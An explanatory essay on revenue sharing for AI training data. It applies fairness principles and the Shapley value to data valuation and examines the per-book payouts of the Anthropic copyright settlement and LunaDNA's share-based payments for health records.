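# Paying the people whose data trains a model: revenue sharing and the design of data marketplaces

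## How one model's revenue can be split among many people

Data revenue sharing means paying the people whose data trained an artificial intelligence model out of the money the model earns. Economists have long studied how to divide the proceeds of joint work, and nearly every commercial model is joint work. For example, a diagnostic tool is trained on scans from thousands of patients, and a chatbot on the writing of millions of people. The people who supply the data are contributors, and each item they supply, such as a photo, recording, book or medical file, is a record.

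A model is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers. To train it, a developer feeds in a batch of records, measures how far the formula's output is from the right answer, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. By the end, each number reflects many records, so no part of the model belongs to one contributor in the way that a chapter belongs to its author. The revenue also comes in as a single sum for the whole model.

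Contributors rarely sell directly to the developer. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, trace a chain from the people who generate data to aggregators that hold it in bulk, such as social networks and photo libraries, and then to the firms that turn it into models and sell the results. A data marketplace sits in the middle of this chain. It sells data from many contributors, or models trained on that data, then keeps part of the price and passes on the rest. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, give two reasons why middlemen persist. A lone contributor has too little data to be worth a laboratory's time, and buyers face a "verification paradox" because they can't judge a dataset without seeing it, but can copy it once they have.

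### How much reaches contributors at all

How much of the revenue goes to contributors is a separate question from how that money is divided among them. A developer could measure each person's contribution precisely and still pay out only one per cent of its income.

In most data deals on public record, contributors receive nothing. Jia, Oala and colleagues collected 73 deals. Only six mentioned sharing revenue with contributors, and the researchers could find an actual sum for only one of those, $2,500. Reddit had data licences worth $203 million by early 2024 and passed none of the money on to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas looked for payment of any kind and found it in 7 of 24 major deals; in the other 17, only intermediaries earned anything. The exceptions they mention include Le Monde, whose journalists used union leverage to win a 25% share, and HarperCollins,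 which licensed books at $5,000 a title and split the money equally with authors. Private contracts may look different, though companies that pay contributors well have an incentive to publicize it.

### Why a record has no natural price

Many firms can use the same medical records or driving data at the same time, whereas a worker can sell an hour to only one employer. Economists call this property of data nonrivalry, and Jones and Tonetti (2020) build their analysis on it in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compares data with land, labour and capital and finds that, of the four, only data is nonrival and only data can be copied at almost no cost.

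Because data can be reused, a price that is fair for one use may be a poor price for unlimited use. It therefore matters whether a contributor gets a one-off price or a royalty, meaning a later payment that depends on resale or use. Another copy also costs next to nothing to supply, so the cost of production sets no floor under the price. Jones and Tonetti argue that society gains when data is spread widely, but that firms may hoard it for fear of competitors. They argue that consumers who owned their data would weigh privacy against the income from selling it to many buyers, which comes close to the best outcome. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that reuse has limits, since data goes stale and test questions lose their use as a test once they have leaked into training data.

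The other difficulty is that nobody can price a record by inspecting it alone, because its value depends on the data it is combined with and the task it is used for. *A Survey on Data Pricing* (Pei, 2020) gives the example of a single customer's purchase, which may be useless to a retailer after anonymisation but becomes valuable when combined with many others. Yet a record that would be valuable to a buyer with nothing similar is nearly worthless to one who already holds ten thousand like it. *What is my data worth?* (Jia, 2020) notes that the file of a patient with a given disease helps most in a model that predicts that disease.

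### Four standards of fairness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* surveys principles meant for whole societies, and four of them apply fairly easily to a group of data contributors.

The simplest way to split revenue is equally. The usual justification is that people are moral equals and equal amounts best express this. For data, an equal split is also practical because nobody has to measure what each person's data contributed. The standard objection is that unequal pay can leave everyone better off, because higher pay draws out more and better work. An equal split also leaves open whether to pay the same per person or the same per record. Paying per record is a pro rata rule, meaning that payment is proportional to a simple count.

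A second tradition holds that people deserve pay for their effort, or for what they give up. This is appealing because effort is more or less within a person's control. For data, the basis for pay would be the participation cost, which includes time, trouble and lost privacy. Somebody who lets strangers read her psychiatric notes gives up more than somebody who photographs a lamp post, even if the photograph is more useful. But participation costs are hard to measure, and a buyer may end up paying for a lot of useless work.

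Paying people according to their contribution rests on John Locke's idea that people deserve the product of their labour or its value. The main objection, which John Rawls made famous, is that productivity depends heavily on luck. This is especially clear with data, since a patient with a rare disease may contribute more than a hundred healthy volunteers even though she did nothing to bring that about.

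Robert Nozick rejected all such patterns. On his view, a distribution is just if people got what they have through just acquisition and just transfer, so whatever price the parties freely agreed is fair. This respects people's authority over what is theirs, but it also depends on the history and bargaining position behind each agreement. Nozick conceded that one could not use his theory to judge actual societies without an account of how to rectify past injustice. For data, the weak point is consent. Jia, Oala and colleagues note that aggregators often rely on terms of service that users accepted before the current generation of models existed, so it is a stretch to say that those users agreed to this use of their data.

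These standards can conflict within a single payment. Moriarty (2020), in *What's in a Wage?*, argues that a wage is at once a reward, an incentive and a price, and that what justifies it as one may not justify it as another. People in different countries also disagree about what is fair. Researchers asked 65,000 people in 60 countries about inequality, and had them decide whether real online workers should get a bonus for performance or by lottery. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press summary of the study, people on average accepted inequality more readily when it came from work than from chance, but acceptance of inequality due to luck was high in China and India. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, found the merit-based view most common in the West and substantial support for egalitarian and libertarian views in many countries. A marketplace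 that recruits contributors worldwide should probably not assume that they all see pay for contribution as the obvious rule.

### Three contributors and one model

Suppose three people, A, B and C, supply data for one model. A and B hold identical data, such as a recording of a conversation between them, and C holds different data. A model trained on A's data, B's data or both is worth 60, since a second copy adds nothing. A model trained on C's data alone is worth 40, and one trained on C's data plus A's, B's or both is worth 100. These values define a value function, which gives the worth of a model trained on any subset of the contributors' data. For now, assume that the contributors receive the whole 100.

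An equal split gives A, B and C 33.3 each. C could reasonably object, because A and B together supplied one recording but collect two thirds of the money. Splitting the money equally between distinct datasets would instead give A and B 25 each and C 50.

Paying people by contribution requires a way to measure it. The most direct measure is marginal contribution, which is how much the model's value falls when one person's data is removed and everyone else's is kept. Without A's data, the model is still worth 100 because B's copy remains, so A's marginal contribution is 0. B's is 0 for the same reason. Without C's data, the value falls from 100 to 60, so C's marginal contribution is 40. Paying each person their marginal contribution would give C 40 and A and B nothing, leaving 60 undistributed. This is odd, because removing both A's and B's data would cut the model's value by more than half,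 from 100 to 40.

Paying by marginal contribution can also overpay contributors. Suppose D holds medical images and E holds the diagnoses that go with them, and the model earns 100 with both and nothing with either alone. Each has a marginal contribution of 100, so the payments total twice the revenue. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) finds that this rule pays less than the Shapley value when contributors' data are very similar and more when the data complement each other.

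Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central solution concept in cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can achieve together and how they might divide it. The method adds contributors one at a time, credits each with the value they add on joining, and averages those credits over every possible order of joining, of which there are six for three people.

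| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| **Average** | **30** | **30** | **40** |

Whichever of A and B comes first takes the 60, and each comes first half the time. In symbols, the Shapley value of contributor *i* is

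$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all contributors, *n* is their number, *S* runs over every group that leaves out *i* (including the empty group), |*S*| is the size of that group, and *v* is the value function. The term in square brackets is what *i* adds to the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. Of the four groups without A, A adds 60 to the empty group (weight 1/3) and to C alone (weight 1/6), and nothing to B alone or to B and C together. The total for A is 60 × 1/3 + 60 × 1/6 = 20 + 10 = 30, as in the table.

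Every group in the sum needs its own trained model. Three contributors require seven models, and thirty would require more than a billion, so methods for real models, such as Data Shapley, rely on estimates. Each person's pay also falls as more people hold the same data. If sixty people held the recording that A and B share, each would get 1. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) studies how one owner's Shapley value changes as the number of other owners grows.

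The same arithmetic can help set the contributors' overall share by counting the developer as a fourth participant. If no data earns anything without the developer, the Shapley values are 60 for the developer, 20 for C and 10 each for A and B. The developer takes half of the value of C's irreplaceable data, but two thirds of the value of the recording that A and B both hold. This assumes that no one could replace the developer, which a competitor with similar skills would soon disprove, so the 60 is better read as an illustration than as a fair rate.

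### Four properties, and the case for and against each

People usually justify the Shapley value with a theorem. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, states that it is the only division that pays out the group's full value and satisfies three other conditions: equal pay for equal contribution, no pay for no contribution, and additivity. How much the theorem proves about fairness depends on how good these conditions are.

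Full distribution means that payments add up to the whole sum available. Jia calls it a natural requirement, because contributors would expect to receive the total benefit. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) lists it as a desirable extra rather than a matter of fairness, and according to *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024), Kwon and Zou argue that data valuation can do without it. That seems right when the aim is only to sort good records from bad ones, because only the ranking matters. When the aim is to pay people, any undistributed money has to go to someone, and under the marginal-contribution rule the developer would keep 60 of the 100 by default. Full distribution does not ensure that the sum itself is fair, since a scheme that gives contributors one per cent of revenue and divides all of that one per cent among them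 meets the requirement.

Equal pay for equal contribution requires that two people get the same amount if each would add the same to any group. It sounds beyond dispute until one asks where the data came from. Suppose B never took part in a conversation and merely cleaned up A's file. The Shapley value still gives them 30 each. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) makes this objection about redundant data that somebody derives from an original, which leaves the original contributors with half of the surplus. Its remedy is to value the raw data first. In the example that means counting only the orders in which A arrives before B, and the payments become 60, 0 and 40. The catch is that someone must know who came first. Jia, Oala and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% omitted licence information, so records of origin are often missing as well. And if A and B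 really did hold the conversation together, favouring either would be arbitrary. (Replication, the submission of copies under several identities to collect more than once, exploits the same property, and the MIT design for a data marketplace deals with it.)

The rule that people who contribute nothing are paid nothing protects everyone else's pay from people who upload noise. It applies only to people whose data adds nothing to any possible pool. A adds nothing to the full pool but adds 60 to an empty one, so the rule doesn't justify paying A nothing. The objection to the rule is that it ignores effort and cost. A patient who sat through a long scan that proved useless bore the same burden as one whose scan was informative, and neither could have known beforehand. A flat fee for taking part plus a share based on contribution would meet this objection, but it would break the rule.

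Additivity requires that a contributor's pay from two tasks together equal the sum of the pay from each. If the 100 comes from two products, one worth 60 that needs the shared recording and one worth 40 that needs C's data, A and B split the 60 and C takes the 40, which gives the same result as before. Jia values additivity because it extends the method from one task to many. It also prevents a company from changing anybody's pay by merging or splitting its accounts. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, see no need for it, since one can define a single value function over all the tasks from the start. However, dropping additivity may still lead to the Shapley value. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced additivity and the rule about no contribution with the requirement that nobody's pay fall when their marginal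 contributions all rise or stay the same. Together with full distribution and equal treatment, this again leaves only the Shapley value.

Yan and Procaccia prefer a different test, the core. A division is in the core if every group of contributors gets at least what it could earn by itself, so no group has a reason to leave. They report that studies of behaviour in market settings support the core more strongly than the Shapley value as a prediction of how people divide money. In the example, no division is in the core, because A alone could earn 60, B 60 and C 40, which adds up to 160 when only 100 is available. Their fallback, the least core, makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. Here it gives 30, 30 and 40, the same as the Shapley values, which leaves A and B each 30 short of what they could earn alone. Even that shortfall is somewhat notional, because if A and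 B both left and offered the same recording, each would have to undercut the other.

All of these rules take the value function as given, but a developer observes only one entry in it, the revenue of the model on sale. The rest are guesses about models that nobody sold. Diehl and Wilson (2025) show in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that these guesses leave the analyst a lot of discretion. Some methods cannot produce a model from very few records, so the analyst has to decide what a tiny group is worth, and one popular software package ignores groups of fewer than five records by default. Suppose the developer in the example reasonably decides that one person's data is too little for a usable model and sets the value of A, B and C alone to zero, leaving the value of every larger group unchanged. The Shapley values become 26.7, 26.7 and 46.7, so C gains 6.7 at the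 expense of A and B, although the model and its revenue are the same. Diehl and Wilson also found that a search that takes little computation can find, among equally defensible value functions, the one that most favours a chosen group.

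## The equal payment per book in the Anthropic copyright settlement

Paying the same sum for every record means the payer doesn't have to measure each record's contribution or guess the worth of models that nobody sold. The Anthropic settlement, the largest copyright class settlement in US history, pays an equal amount for each book.

In August 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for using their books without permission. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* reports that Anthropic downloaded over seven million pirated copies from two "shadow" libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on legally acquired books was fair use, which in US copyright law permits some copying without a licence,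 but that the piracy was not. He then allowed a class action over the piracy alone, in which the three authors represented every copyright owner of a defined set of the pirated books. Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion.

The settlement money resolves claims over pirated copies. It is a fixed sum, not a share of revenue, so it will not grow if Claude earns more. Anthropic has also represented that no part of either pirated library was in the training data of any model it released commercially, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The settlement still required dividing a very large sum among the owners of hundreds of thousands of works that a developer had collected for AI training.

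### From $1.5 billion to $3,127 a book

The division began with a list of eligible works. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Anthropic had to have downloaded the book, and the book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, the ASIN. It also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration had to come either before the download or within three months of publication. These registration rules come partly from the law on statutory damages, which courts can award without proof of loss, but only for works registered in time. The final list had 482,460 titles.

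Owners had until 30 March 2026 to file claims. The money was divided only among claimed books, and a claim from any one owner was enough to include a book, so each additional book claimed lowered the payment for the others. Eleven days before the deadline, owners had claimed 264,809 titles, which would have paid about $4,876 each by the calculation in the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). A rush of claims then raised the total to 440,490 titles, or 91.3% of the list, compared with a usual rate of around 10% in class actions.

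Deducting the $187.5 million in fees that the class's lawyers requested would have left about $2,931 per title. In July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, cut the fees to about $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's recalculation with the approved figures. The last column of the table below divides each approved figure by the 440,490 claimed titles.

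| | Total | Per claimed title |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 | $3,405 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 | −$231 |
| Litigation expenses | −$2,635,197 | −$6 |
| Reserve for administration and later costs | −$18,220,000 | −$41 |
| Awards to the three named authors | −$45,000 | −$0.10 |
| **Left for owners** | **$1,377,538,692** | **$3,127** |

Interest on the fund will add a little to this.

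The first payments went out in the week of 23 November 2026. Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026) reported that they had begun to reach authors, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported that Milan had confirmed receiving hers. Each title in this round earned $2,203.56, about 70% of the full amount. The rest depends on Anthropic's final deposit of $450 million plus interest, due within thirty days of its stock market listing. The company listed on 19 November, so the deposit should arrive by about 19 December.

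### When one book has several owners

The rights holders for each book still have to divide its payment. When an author licenses a book exclusively to a publisher in return for royalties, the law treats the publisher as the legal owner of the publishing rights and the author as their "beneficial" owner, so both had a claim on the $3,127. Judge Alsup postponed approval of the settlement in September 2025, asking, among other things, how the owners would handle disputes over their shares. Two weeks later, the authors and publishers proposed an optional even split.

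For trade and university press books, the author's side and the publisher's side each get half if both choose the default, and co-authors divide their half equally. A sole author then receives about $1,564, and each of two co-authors about $782. Claimants whose contract sets different shares can ask for those instead. Authors who published the book themselves, or who have regained their rights, receive the full payment. Textbooks and professional books from educational publishers have no default, because most of their contracts have no standard split for this kind of money. Each claimant declares a percentage in good faith, based on the contract.

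Many authors are unhappy with the default, which splits each payment evenly between author and publisher. Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about bad practice in publishing, calls the split somewhat arbitrary, though it follows a common contract clause on sharing the proceeds of copyright suits. The blog calculated that the publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list and about $1,500 for each, would receive some $21 million, so equal payments per book can give recipients very unequal totals. A commenter on the blog defended the split as far more generous to authors than a typical royalty. The contracts share a weakness with old terms of service, since few authors who had signed by the summer of 2022, when Anthropic finished downloading, are likely to have had AI training in mind.

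Some writers had no legal share of the payment. Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, owns about 400 of the listed works under work-for-hire contracts, under which the company that commissions the writing owns it from the start. The allocation plan allowed the company to keep the whole payment for each work, but it chose to give the money, about $1.2 million according to Faisal, to the people who wrote the books.

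Disputes surfaced in September 2026, when the administrator sent each claimant a notice showing who else had claimed each book and what percentage they wanted. *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026) covered the confusion. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) recorded that some publishers had claimed 100% when they meant to choose the default, and the administrator had to correct their entries. Others claimed a share of books whose rights had gone back to the author. Owners had 60 days, twice the original period, to settle such conflicts among themselves. If they can't agree, a court-appointed special master, Theodore Cheng, decides, and nobody can appeal his decision. Books still in dispute were left out of the November payment. Faisal says many publishers are still contesting authors' shares of out-of-print titles.

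### What it cost to find and pay the owners

Because every book received the same payment, the administrator, JND Legal Administration, didn't have to value individual books, but it did have to find their owners. The firm gathered contact details from more than 170 publishers, several writers' organizations, the Copyright Office, the ISBN registry and Amazon. It wrote to 594,945 potential owners, and its notices reached 506,194 of them, who were connected to 99.5% of the listed titles. These figures come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which also gives the firm's estimated expenses as about $15 million.

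That is $34 per claimed title, or roughly 1% of what the title earns. It leaves out the hours that authors and publishers spent checking each other's percentages, and the lawyers' $231 per title, which is better counted as a cost of winning the money than of dividing it. The $34 covers a search for owners, a notice and a payment. None of these gets much cheaper when the item is worth less, so a scheme that paid $5 per record couldn't afford them. Books are also unusually easy to trace, since they carry a unique number and many have a registered owner. Forum posts and snapshots have neither, so finding their owners would probably cost more, for a much smaller payment.

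### Is the same sum for every book fair?

Under the settlement, each listed book earns the same $3,127, regardless of its length, sales or usefulness to a model. An author with three listed books receives three payments, so the rule is pro rata, like the payments photo libraries make by number of images.

For the three contributors in the first section, the rule gives A and B 25 each for the recording they share, and C 50. Their Shapley values were 30, 30 and 40, so the rule overpays C by 10 and underpays A and B by 5 each. The error would be much larger if the recording were worth 95 and C's data 5, because C would still get half of the money.

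The rule handles duplicates well. Payment is per title, so A and B gain nothing by each submitting the recording, as long as someone recognises that the two files are the same. The rule would be easier to exploit by splitting, because an author who expected a standing payment per title could earn more by publishing one long book as five short ones. Nobody could do that in the settlement, because eligibility depended on which books Anthropic had downloaded and when the copyright owners had registered them, and both were already fixed when the parties drew up the list.

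The better argument for equal sums is that the payment compensates for a legal wrong. US law sets statutory damages per work, and each owner on the list suffered the same wrong, unauthorised copying of a book, whatever the book's length. Anthropic also maintains that none of the pirated files helped to train a commercially released model. If so, payment by contribution to those models would have had the absurd result of paying every owner nothing. The argument from compensation doesn't apply to a marketplace where people supply data willingly and the buyer pays for what it gets out of the data.

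Equal payments also keep disputes small. Because the fund is fixed, paying more for one book means paying less for the others, so a rule based on sales or quality would give each owner a reason to contest everyone else's figures. With equal payments, only the few owners of a book can dispute its share. The disputes of September 2026 were between owners of the same book.

### What objectors told the court

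The court received 54 objections and comments, and Judge Martínez-Olguín overruled every objection. Writer Beware's summary of them includes complaints about the notices, the list, the registration rule, the lawyers' fees and the size of the fund, but no complaint that longer or more popular books should earn more. Pawlak (2026) reports in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* that the judge found the settlement treats class members "equitably relative to each other".

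Those who thought the sum too low pointed to the legal maximum of $150,000 per work. The judge answered that the authors might have lost at trial and recovered nothing, and that a multi-billion-dollar verdict would also have been risky, because courts have questioned whether such large totals respect due process. She also noted that $3,000 is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. Neither the minimum nor the maximum is a good guide to a fair sum. Across 482,460 works, the minimum would come to about $362 million and the maximum to $72 billion, more than a court was likely to let stand. Her point about the risk of losing is stronger, since the claims were new and an appeal against the class was already under way. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some writers see the payment as small next to the continuing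 threat from generative AI.

Owners of books left off the list have a more serious complaint, because they receive nothing. The Italian publisher Newton Compton Editori was among those who asked the judge to widen the class or the list. The judge replied that people outside the class had no standing to object, and that they keep their claims because the settlement does not cover them. But a claim for a book registered too late is worth much less, since the owner cannot ask for statutory damages and would have to prove an actual loss. Registering the book was often the publisher's job. Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what they lost through its failure to register, and the Authors Guild hopes other publishers will do the same.

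Owners who expected to do better alone could opt out and sue. An equal sum should be least attractive to the owners of the most valuable books, but only 350 valid opt-outs arrived on time, covering 1,802 titles, or less than 0.4% of the list. The low number is some evidence that owners found the payment acceptable, although some may have stayed in because a single author who turns down $1,564 must also find a lawyer willing to take the case. A group of 100 authors and publishers who opted out has since filed joined lawsuits.

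## LunaDNA's price list for health records

Equal payment per item is harder to defend for health records than for books, because one contributor may provide a complete genome and another a five-minute survey. LunaDNA, a San Diego company, dealt with this by publishing a price for each type of record. It began paying contributors in December 2018, in shares instead of cash, and closed on 31 January 2024.

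Dawn Barry and Robert Kain, two former executives of the DNA-sequencing company Illumina, founded the business in 2017. It had two parts. LunaDNA, LLC held the rights to use the data, and contributors owned its shares. LunaPBC, a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit), managed LunaDNA and owned the software. Drug companies and other researchers would pay to search the anonymised records or find patients for studies, and contributors would receive part of the profit in proportion to their shares. LunaDNA sold access to data rather than a trained model, but it had to divide one pool of income among people who had supplied very different data.

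The prices below come from LunaDNA's *Preliminary Offering Circular* (2021), which described the shares to people thinking of joining. The last column shows a year's payment at 2 cents a share, the level below which LunaDNA could skip its dividend.

| Record | Shares | Stated value | Payment at 2 cents a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 300 | $21.00 | $6.00 |
| Exome (the genes only, about 1% of the genome) | 150 | $10.50 | $3.00 |
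| Consumer DNA test, such as 23andMe's | 50 | $3.50 | $1.00 |
| 20 days of data from a certified medical device | 10 | $0.70 | $0.20 |
| Prescription report | 4 | $0.28 | $0.08 |
| 20 days of data from a fitness tracker | 2 | $0.14 | $0.04 |
| Clinical health record | 1 | $0.07 | $0.02 |
| Five minutes of survey questions | 1 | $0.07 | $0.02 |

Newcomers had to supply genetic data before they could earn shares for anything else. The number of shares earned for each type of data could also change. LunaDNA's *Preliminary Offering Circular* (2018) offered 4 shares for each clinical report, but three years later a clinical record earned 1 share.

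### How management arrived at the values

US rules required LunaDNA to put a fair value on whatever it accepted in return for its shares. Nobody was selling similar data that the contributor could withdraw at any time, so management made three estimates of the value of one type of record, the file from a consumer DNA test, and priced all other records relative to it.

One method LunaDNA's management used started from the price of the tests. Consumers could often buy a test for $50, and a laboratory that provided the analysis without the data file charged $35, so management valued the file at $15. It then assumed that the average person would license the file to four companies, which gave $3.75 per licence. Management chose four using its own judgement, although it had counted at least 25 companies that accepted such files. Dividing the $15 among 25 licences would give 60 cents per licence.

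Another estimate used the market for patient records, which sellers listed at $7 to $50 each. Management took $20 as a middle price and assumed that such a record held 30% of the information an active contributor would eventually supply, which put the value of all that person's data at $67. Management valued the DNA file at 5% of that total, or $3.33. Using the lowest and highest record prices would have given a range of $1.17 to $8.33.

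The remaining estimate was based on a forecast of LunaDNA's own earnings. Management assumed the company would earn nothing until it had a million members, which it expected in the fourth year. Because start-ups are risky, management discounted future earnings by 50% to 55% a year, arriving at $3.35 per DNA file.

The three estimates averaged $3.48. Management assigned 50 shares to the file, which made each share worth about 7 cents and gave the smallest items on the list a whole number of shares. The fact that the estimates fall within 42 cents of each other is weak evidence that they are right, since modest changes to the assumptions would have moved them much further apart. LunaDNA's accounts placed the valuation in the category for assets whose value depends on inputs with little or no market data.

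The other prices depended on still broader judgements. Management considered a tumour's whole genome about six times as informative as a consumer test, so it awarded 300 shares for the genome and 150 for the exome. It judged that two years of monthly ten-minute surveys were worth roughly as much as one DNA file. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Management valued a patient record at $20 when estimating the price of DNA, but a contributor would have needed about 286 clinical records at 7 cents each to earn $20 in shares. A patient might accumulate that many test results and procedures during a long illness, but not from a few check-ups.

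### The dividend rule

LunaDNA's operating agreement required it to distribute its accumulated net earnings at least once a year if it had the cash. The manager could skip a year if the payment would come to less than 2 cents a share after the cost of making it. By 30 November 2021 the company had issued 368,392 shares, so the smallest compulsory dividend would have been about $7,400 in total.

A minimum payment makes sense, since finding and paying owners in the Anthropic settlement cost about $34 per book, and the holder of one consumer DNA test at LunaDNA would have been owed a dollar. But LunaDNA set its minimum per share, not per person. The manager could therefore have skipped a 1-cent dividend, even though it would have paid $6 to somebody with 600 shares as well as 5 cents to somebody with 5. A minimum per person, with smaller balances carried forward, would have saved most of the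 same costs without holding back the larger payments.

The two-cent threshold was also high, at 29% of the shares' stated value of 7 cents. The company could have earned a quarter of that value every year without having to pay a dividend. It kept any earnings it didn't pay out and could add them to a later dividend, but anyone who withdrew their data lost their claim to them.

Before paying shareholders, LunaDNA owed LunaPBC a fee of half its net revenue (revenue after operating expenses), plus everything it received from non-profit customers. To pay 2 cents on each issued share, LunaDNA would have needed about $14,700 of net revenue from commercial customers. Its 2021 costs were about $205,000, so it would have needed about $220,000 in total revenue, before repaying anything it already owed.

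### How many people joined and what they earned

The number of shares gives a rough limit on the number of shareholders. If each shareholder had supplied only one consumer DNA test, which earned 50 shares, the 368,392 shares would have belonged to about 7,400 people. Some may have held fewer than 50, since a test of selected genes earned only 10, but anyone who added surveys or health records held more. Four of LunaPBC's senior staff held 1,346 shares between them, an average of 337. If that was typical, there were only about 1,100 shareholders. The platform probably had more users than shareholders, because contributors could donate data without taking shares and only US residents could receive shares.

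LunaDNA had no revenue in 2019 and $11,813 in 2020. The accounts in LunaDNA's *Regulation A Offering Circular* (2022), which appear to cover 2021, show revenue of $56,231. The company lost about $148,000 in 2020 and $149,000 the next year. LunaPBC covered the losses and recorded most of the money as a debt that LunaDNA owed.

There is no sign that LunaDNA ever paid a dividend. Its accounts show no distributions up to June 2021 and no cash at the end of 2019 or 2020 or in June 2021. Global Genes' *LunaDNA Shutting Down* (2024) reports that it still had no cash or liquid assets in June 2022. Delaware law would have blocked a dividend anyway, because it bars a company of this kind from distributing money when its debts exceed the fair value of its assets. At the end of 2020 LunaDNA had debts of $161,770 and assets of $34,456. All but $1,890 of those assets consisted of contributors' data, valued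 at 7 cents a share.

The business could also earn money from contributors beyond the $56,231. The management agreement let LunaPBC keep all the income from services such as helping a drug company keep patients in a trial, and from introducing researchers to contributors in the early years. LunaDNA's accounts do not show how much LunaPBC made this way, and a contributor's stake in LunaDNA gave no claim on it.

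### Would the dividends have been fair?

A price list sets payment by the type of record, regardless of what the record adds to the pool. Suppose that A and B are identical twins, C is unrelated to them, and each uploads a consumer DNA test. With the values from the first section, the Shapley value is 30 each for A and B and 40 for C. Under the price list, all three receive 50 shares each, and so a third of any dividend. If C uploads a whole genome instead, C holds 300 of the 400 shares and receives 75 of the 100, even if no buyer needs the extra detail.

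LunaDNA rejected a DNA file that overlapped by more than 95% with an earlier one, but it seems to have compared each file only with the same person's previous uploads. That would stop someone from selling one test twice through the same account. Identical twins could both earn shares, which seems right since each gave up their own privacy. The check would do little against a person with two accounts, so LunaDNA relied there on its power to ask for proof of identity and to cancel shares issued for somebody else's data.

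All of the company's revenue in 2020 and the first half of 2021 came from one agreement with a drug company, under which LunaPBC was to build a community of patients with a particular disease. If there had been a dividend, a healthy person would have received as much per share as a patient whose illness had attracted the customer. That would have underpaid the patient if payment is meant to reflect contribution. But nobody could know in advance which diseases drug companies would pay to study, so a common pool worked as a kind of insurance, and researchers also need healthy people for comparison. Patients who joined a specific study could also agree on separate payments with the researchers.

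The prices were very low for the effort involved. Surveys earned 84 cents an hour in shares. Sequencing a whole genome cost about $1,000 at the time, so the $21 reward gave no one a reason to have it done. The scheme could attract only people who already had their data or who cared about the research. Xconomy's *LunaDNA Offers Stock for Data in Bid to Build Research Database* described the rewards as a "feel-good boost" and "a bit of pocket change". LunaDNA itself warned people not to take part if they expected a financial return. It also warned that a data leak could identify a contributor's relatives, who received no shares.

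### The right to leave

LunaDNA called its database "community-owned", but shareholders had little control over it. They could vote only to appoint a liquidator if the company dissolved while it had no manager. LunaPBC could change the operating agreement, the dividend rules and its own fee without their consent, and they could not remove it or sell their shares. The agreement also freed LunaPBC from the usual legal duty to act in shareholders' interests. Shareholders had to take most disputes to private arbitration in San Diego, where the loser paid the winner's costs, and they could not bring class actions.

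In return, contributors had the right to withdraw their data, the one right that the manager could not remove without their consent. LunaDNA had to give them 30 days' notice before most changes that might harm them, so that they could leave first. Leaving cancelled their shares without payment, and LunaDNA could not recall results that researchers had already taken away.

The company argued in its defence that contributors had given it only a limited, non-exclusive right to their data, which they could cancel at any time. On this view, contributors should have the same kind of rights as people who share data with other businesses, and the risk of losing contributors would give the company a reason to treat them well. That is a reasonable defence of a data licence, though few people would call this arrangement ownership.

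A person's bargaining power when threatening to leave is their marginal contribution, which is 0 for A and 40 for C in the first section's example, and close to zero for most people in a large database. A group that left together could do real damage, but the agreement barred shareholders from seeing the list of members or their contact details, which made it difficult to organise a group exit.

### Why securities law applied, and what it cost

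LunaDNA at first planned to pay contributors in its own cryptocurrency but switched to shares because the rules for digital currencies were unclear. Shares that entitle their holders to part of a company's profits are securities, and US law requires companies to register securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before offering them to the public, unless an exemption applies. LunaDNA used Regulation A, which exempted offerings of up to $50 million. The SEC still had to review the offering, but this route was usually cheaper than a full stock market listing.

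Regulation A allows payment in something other than cash. John Tishler, the lawyer who led the application, told Xconomy that he didn't believe anybody had data in mind when the rule was written. His discussions with the SEC took longer than usual, and the agency approved the offering in December 2018.

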